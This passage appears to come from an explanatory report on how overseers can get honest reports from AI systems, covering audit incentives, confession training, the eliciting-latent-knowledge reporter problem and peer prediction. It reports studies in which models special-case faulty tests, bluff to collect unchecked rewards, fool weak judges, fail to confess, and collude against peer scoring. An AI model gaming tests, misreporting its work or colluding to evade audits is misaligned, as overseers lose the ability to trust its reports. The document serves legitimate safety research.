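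The earlier formula, *f* = (*m* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*), shows how demanding this can be. Suppose 20% of reports are faulty and an AI judge examines all of them for free. If it is right about 90% of both faulty and sound reports, and people estimate its *d* and *a* from a random sample, they need about 88% as many human audits as they would without it. If it is right 80% of the time, they need nearly three times as many. (Methods that combine the human and AI verdicts report by report can do better.)

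Those human audits also have to be correct. If some people can judge the work, a few expensive experts can measure how reliable an assistant is, and the assistant can then examine everything else. When nobody can judge the work, the overseer has to assume that the assistant is about as reliable as it was on easier work, and that whatever makes the work too hard for people doesn't also make it too hard for the assistant.

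## Incentives for honest reports when the auditor cannot judge the answer

An overseer who can't judge an answer may still be able to give the AI a reason to answer honestly. Tax offices encourage honest reports by threatening penalties. But an AI agent has no money to lose, and it has usually finished running before anyone audits its report, so a threat may have no effect. A penalty's effect on an AI depends mostly on whether the developer applies it during training or afterwards.

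### Penalties during training and after it

During training, a penalty is a low score, and it works even on a model that never weighs the risk of getting caught. Suppose a misreport scores *g* more than an honest report before any audit, and the developer deducts *F* whenever a report fails an audit. Honest reports then score at least as well on average if *p*·(*d* − *a*)·*F* ≥ *g*, which is the deterrence condition again. A taxpayer could use this condition to work out whether cheating pays, but in training it determines whether the scores favor honest reports or misreports.

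Training can also make misreports that graders miss more common, as with the subtle flaws described earlier. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a grader can check only one of two possible answers. In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it says the function has a bug, it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm this. No test can prove that a function is correct, so the reward pays *b* for that answer without checking it. Faced with a buggy function, the model can bluff and collect *b* for certain, or look for the bug and collect *r* if it succeeds, which happens with probability *s*. To a first approximation, training favours honesty if

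*s*·*r*/*b* > 1

Before this training, one of the models supplied a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts. If both answers earn the same reward, trying to show a bug earns on average only 0.735 times as much as calling the function correct, so training should teach the model to bluff by calling buggy functions correct. To prevent this, the reward for finding a bug must be at least 1.36 times the reward for calling the function correct.

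In the experiments, which used small models on simple tasks, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. But too large a reward for bugs also backfired. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On a related logic task, the researchers could still read the right answer from a model's internal activity after it had stopped answering honestly, so training had changed what the model reported but had not removed its ability to work out the answer.

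After training, a penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent knows about it and takes it into account, though the developer can also use the misreports it catches to train the next version. Some deployed models do respond to oversight. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 sixty coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated on 22 of them by writing code that recognised the faulty test. It cheated on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when told "This session is recorded", and on 1 when told plainly not to write special cases for the tests.

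The plain instruction worked at least as well as the warnings, so fear of getting caught may not explain much of the effect. A warning about cheating also conveys that someone would consider this behaviour cheating.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *CheatBench* (2026), agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less often. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly, and increased it in one condition.

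In experiments where people contribute to a shared pot, they often contribute more once they can pay to punish each other, but language-model agents can contribute less. In the human study behind *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment raised the final contribution by about twelve tokens. Among language-model agents, it lowered the contribution by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also found that contributions fell, with the largest drops among the models that spent the most on punishment. These are games between equals rather than audits, but they show that it is risky to assume an institution will affect AI agents as it affects people.

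Models follow incentives much more closely when someone spells them out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. Suppose changing one part would change the answer half the time, so the truthful score is 0.5. An auditor who tries only three changes will measure 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a truthful report loses points. If the auditor mostly checks the parts the model rates as important, the model can avoid this loss by rating every part as unimportant. When the researchers told the models the payoffs, five commercial models switched almost completely between truthful reports and this evasion as the audit rule changed.

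An overseer who wants to deter a deployed model therefore has to test how that model responds, and preferably state the consequences outright.

### Giving the auditor a reason to audit

If the grader is another AI in training, it needs incentives too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model training as a game between a *solver*, which does the work, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to have it examined. In their simplest version, an examination always reaches the right verdict. The solver's *deterrence margin*, in the notation used so far, is

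*p*·*F* − *g*

Training pushes the solver towards honest work when the margin is positive and away from it when the margin is negative. If the examination can reach the wrong verdict and the solver doesn't always produce what it was aiming for, the margin becomes

*p*·(1 − 2*ε*)·(*d* − *a*)·*F* − *g*

Here *ε* is the chance that an honest attempt is wrong, and also the chance that a dishonest one is right. With the usual gain and loss, *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, the required audit rate rises from 5% to 6.25% if *ε* is 10%. At *ε* = 50%, honest and dishonest attempts are equally likely to be right, so no audit rate can influence the solver's choice.

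The auditor earns a reward *R* for catching bad work, pays a cost *c* for every audit, and loses a further *w* when it audits good work. If a share *h* of the work is good, an audit is worth, on average,

*R* − *c* − *h*·(*R* + *w*)

Suppose *R* is 10, *c* is 1 and *w* is 2. Auditing is then worthwhile only if less than 75% of the work is good. Once the solver does better than that, training teaches the auditor to stop auditing, and the solver can profit from bad work again. The incentives balance when 75% of the work is good and the auditor audits a share *g*/*F* of all the work, which is 2% with the usual gain and loss.

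If the developer raises the penalty from 5,000 to 50,000, the audit rate at this balance falls to 0.2%, but the share of good work stays at 75%. Raising the auditor's reward from 10 to 100 would help more, because it would raise the share of good work at the balance to 97%. Lijo's reviewer, which stopped looking up figures when it expected clean drafts, behaved much like this auditor.

Training may never settle at the balance, because the solver and the auditor can keep reacting to each other, making bad work and audits rise and fall in turn. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a controller to change the rewards during training. It picks one of eight sets of rewards based on how well the solver and auditor have recently performed together.

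They also propose *random review* to stop a lazy auditor from hiding errors. Every answer the auditor flags goes to a judge, which could be a person or a debate. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability, and the random draw happens only after the answer and the flag are final. An auditor that never flags anything therefore can't keep all bad work from the judge.

Suppose this probability is 5%, and the judge condemns 60% of the bad answers it sees and 20% of the good ones. If the auditor flags nothing, a bad answer has a 3% chance of a penalty and a good one has a 1% chance. With a penalty of 5,000, the expected penalty is 100 higher for a bad answer, just enough to offset the usual gain. Now suppose the auditor flags 10% of bad answers and 40% of good ones. The judge then sees 14.5% of bad answers and 43% of good ones, and condemns 8.7% of all bad answers and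 8.6% of all good ones. The difference in expected penalty falls to 5.

Random review gives every answer some chance of reaching the judge, but if the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones, even reviewing every answer won't ensure that honesty is the AI's best strategy. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that every part of a self-report have some minimum chance of being audited, whatever the model writes about it. They also assume that the audits are right on average.

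Agarwal and colleagues tested the changing rewards, but not random review, on programming tasks. Both agents started as a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that the code would fail. The researchers define the hallucination rate as the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code. It fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while the best of the main alternatives ended at 59.8%. The reported 52% reduction is the difference between those two final rates, relative to the alternative's.

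Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the trained solver submitted wrong code 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer tasks. Declining was usually sensible, since the solver failed 99% of the tasks it had declined when the researchers forced it to answer them. With one fixed set of rewards, the auditor almost stopped auditing, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers ran each method only once, and they could check the answers by running the code. The experiment therefore supports the part of the theory about incentives, but doesn't test what happens when nobody can judge the answer.

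### Two reporters that pass the same audits

Even perfect incentives on work that auditors can judge don't determine what the AI learns. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed a diamond. To predict that video, the model has to represent the tampering in some way.

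The developer therefore trains a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and the developer hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in the other cases. But training could produce either a *direct translator*, which puts what the model has worked out into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video.

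| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | Auditor's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video convincingly | Gone | Safe | Safe |

The two reporters differ only in the third case, where the auditor would mark the honest reporter wrong. An overseer who starts out thinking the two are equally likely will still think so after a million clean audits of the first two kinds. In the overnight experiment, a human simulator would call the comparison fair whenever the research team would have thought it was fair.

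Auditors' mistakes make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator over the direct translator in training. If auditors mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator matches 980 labels, while the human simulator can match all 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for ways that training could fail, so they showed only that it could produce a human simulator, not that it will. They thought it plausible that simple training would produce an honest reporter, because the model has already worked out what is happening and may only need to translate it.

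A developer could try to favour the direct translator by rewarding answers that depend more on the model's internal state, because the human simulator needs only the plan and the video. *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to such proposals. A human simulator could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick among conclusions that a person might reasonably reach. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without revealing what the model had worked out.

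### Rewarding admissions separately

Another approach is to reward honesty separately from the quality of the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession", a report that the model writes after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, whether the answer met each one, and anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

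In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty for confessing is zero, so an AI that cheats and admits it keeps whatever it gained by cheating. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 91% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, but 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

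In a further experiment, OpenAI used a weaker model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the judge with its main answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI argues that this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

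This explanation assumes that the judge can find fault with a false account. In one of OpenAI's examples, the sentences of a letter had to alternate between 12 and 18 words, and even a weak judge can count words once a confession points to them. When a conclusion rests on a statistical argument nobody can follow, "the comparison was fair" may be the easiest account to give. If the judge accepts it, training on confessions can produce a human simulator too.

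OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore expose many lies and shortcuts but miss honest mistakes.

AIs may also confess to faults they don't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since models can invent citations without special training. Suppose 5% of reports have a particular fault, and agents confess to it 90% of the time when it is there. If they also confess in 20% of the cases where it isn't, only 19% of the confessions are true, compared with about 65% if they do so in 2.5% of those cases.

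In related work published by OpenAI, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained models to send an alert whenever they were secretly doing something they shouldn't. For GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful actions that succeeded and went undetected fell from 56% to 6% across 15 test settings. All the training examples involved agents instructed to misbehave, but the trained agents also sent alerts when they misbehaved without such instructions. Prompts designed to defeat the method weakened it, and it held up best when combined with a separate monitor.

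### What training for honesty has shown

Researchers can show that training makes a model more honest only by testing it on questions where it would otherwise have lied. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well even before OpenAI trained it to confess, so some of the improvement may have come from more thorough confessions rather than greater honesty. More thorough confessions are still useful, but an overseer can infer little from them about what the model would do if it had a strong reason to hide something.

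Asking for a report can also reveal cheating. Ghosh asked three Claude models for a final report after they had cheated on impossible tasks, and all 55 reports named the special case in the code. During the tasks, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. They seem to have kept quiet because nobody asked, and an overseer who demanded a report every time would have learned about every cheat. But the models had no obvious reason to lie, and anyone who read the code carefully could have found the special cases.

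Asking a model what it would do in general is less informative than asking what it did in a particular piece of work. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they actually did. When models had only an abstract description of the situation, their direct self-reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour and understated harmful behaviour. Overseers should therefore ask about specific work, preferably with the logs at hand.

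Researchers at Anthropic tested honesty training on models that did lie. Training on honest self-reports raised the average rate of honesty across five unfamiliar tests from 27% to 52%. In three of those tests, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about something unrelated to the honesty training. This is evidence that honesty can spread from one subject to another, but the models still failed to be honest almost half the time. The researchers also tried giving the model a separate section reserved for honest answers, as OpenAI does with confessions, but this worked no better than training the model to be honest in its ordinary answers.

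*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another encouraging study, in which training models to admit simple factual mistakes also made them more likely to admit hidden goals. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the honest answer, whereas the auditors' problem arises when nobody knows it.

### From work people can check to work they cannot

Nobody can directly measure how honest a model is about work that nobody can judge. Researchers can only study how well honesty carries over from easier work to harder work that they can still check, and hope that it also carries over to work they cannot check.

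Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training AI on more and more checkable tasks will improve its performance on everything else, as some people expect. Models have become good at writing, which is a fuzzy task, but people can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models on human feedback about writing itself. That explanation gives no reason to expect the same success on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is unreliable.

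Honesty also does not simply increase with ability. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific requests, evaluators marked between 6.4% and 68.2% of assessments for overclaiming, depending on the model. Two models with almost the same overall quality had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%.

Research on whether ability carries over from easy to hard tasks has produced conflicting results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which models trained on easy examples did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard examples, and others in which training on hard examples worked better. Even if ability carries over well, a model that reports honestly on easy tasks may not do so on hard ones.

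*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting a model to say whether a statement is true without giving it correct answers for that kind of statement. Some methods learn from easy examples, such as which of two numbers is larger. Others use no correct answers and look for consistent patterns in how the model treats statements. All of them can work well on ordinary test questions.

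The researchers then made the questions more like real unsupervised work. They showed a model a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, with a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Many methods became less accurate because they detected the character's agreement instead of the truth. With statements about politics, most methods detected political leaning instead of factual accuracy. No method did reliably well on the harder datasets, and combining methods only partly helped.

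With the fictional character, as with the auditor in the vault, a method meant to detect what is true can instead detect what somebody believes. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which are well behind current ones, and had them answer without reasoning first. Better models might represent truth more clearly, but they might do the same for people's opinions.

A developer could look for human simulators by recreating the competence gap between two groups of people. Ordinary auditors would judge the training cases, and experts would then examine 100 reports on harder work that ordinary auditors tend to misjudge. A direct translator should mostly agree with the experts, and a simulator of ordinary auditors should mostly disagree with them. The result would be strong evidence for work that experts can judge. However, a model that had learned to say what experts would conclude would also pass,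 and it would still be simulating people on work the experts cannot judge.

### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction is a method meant to reward honesty when no one knows the right answer. Economists developed it for situations such as product reviews, where a website can't check whether each reviewer is telling the truth. The method scores each report by how much that report helps predict other people's reports. If several people have seen the same thing, an honest account from one should help predict what the others say.

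Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely each participant was to give its answer, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. The score of participant *s* is

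*S*ₛ = Σₜ Σⱼ [log Prⱼ(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log Prⱼ(*A*ₜ)]

where *A*ₛ is its answer, *t* runs over the participants whose answers the expert tries to predict, and *j* runs over the experts. Using logarithms to base 2, a participant earns one point if its answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to another answer, and loses one if it halves that probability.

Suppose two agents examine an experiment that is as likely to be fair as unfair. Each reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, independently of the other. The expert knows this but can't judge the experiment. Without the first agent's report, it gives the second agent a 50% chance of saying "unfair". If the first agent says "unfair", the chance that the second does too rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The first agent therefore scores log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 if the two agree and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 if they disagree.

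| What the first agent does, if the second is honest | Chance that they agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its conclusion | 68% | 0.10 |
| Always says "fair" | 50% | −0.10 |
| Reports the opposite of its conclusion | 32% | −0.30 |

Honest reporting is the best strategy here even though the expert never learns whether the experiment was fair. The expert only needs to know how one report bears on another, which can be much easier than judging the work.

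Qiu and colleagues tested the method as a training signal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and the method never used the correct answers. The usual alternative, having a model judge each answer directly, recovered less, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

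Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it tended to work better as the gap grew. They suggest that an expert that can solve the problem itself gains little from reading another answer, while a weak expert relies on that answer more, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one hurts it more.

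The results varied a lot, however. In one set of tests, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. A developer can choose the best expert by trying several on questions with known answers, but the same expert may not be best for work that nobody can check. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore worked well in mathematics, where auditors often have other ways to check answers, but helped little in some of the less exact subjects.

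### When the participants share a falsehood

The mathematical guarantee behind peer prediction assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. If they do, honest reporting is an equilibrium, so no participant can gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward.

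Different models learn from different data and may not share a prior. Qiu and colleagues prove a second result for participants and experts whose priors are independent draws from the same population. With enough of them, no participant can gain more than a small amount *ε* by lying. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) · log((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *K*/*δ*)

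Here *I* limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, *L* limits how much priors can differ, *K* is the number of possible answers and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose *I* and *L* are both 1, *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 5%. For a yes-or-no question, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the method often worked with four participants or fewer. However, the guarantee does not cover groups that small, and using many copies of one model does not provide independent draws.

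The guarantees also apply only when one participant lies and the others are honest. If both agents in the earlier example report the opposite of what they conclude, they still agree 68% of the time and still score 0.10 each. If both always say "fair", they always agree. An expert that has learned to expect this gives them zero, because neither report adds any information. But an expert that still expects honest reports gives them 0.44 each, more than they could score by being honest. Training the agents together on this score could teach them the same habit even if they never communicate.

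In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave higher scores to deception when at least half of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert, with 0.36 billion parameters, did better, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers describe collusion as an open problem.

Participants can also agree on something false without anyone lying, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more from the same model. One model gave nine wrong answers, and in four of those cases all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of the other model's eight wrong answers, though these numbers are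 small.

Suppose nine of ten agents believe the overnight comparison was fair because they share a misunderstanding about tuning. The tenth realises it was unfair. If the agents give one-word answers, the tenth helps the expert least and gets the lowest score. The tenth might score higher with a full explanation, because an agent that understands a common mistake can help the expert predict who will make it. But a very weak expert may not be able to use the explanation.

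The overseer could make shared mistakes less likely by adding participants from other developers or giving each agent different evidence. The overseer could also verify a few reports, but peer prediction may then be unnecessary. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) found that, under conditions it describes as very natural, making honesty the best strategy takes fewer verified answers with spot checks alone than with spot checks and peer prediction combined. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when nobody can verify any of the reports, which is also when an overseer is least likely to discover that all the participants believe the same falsehood.
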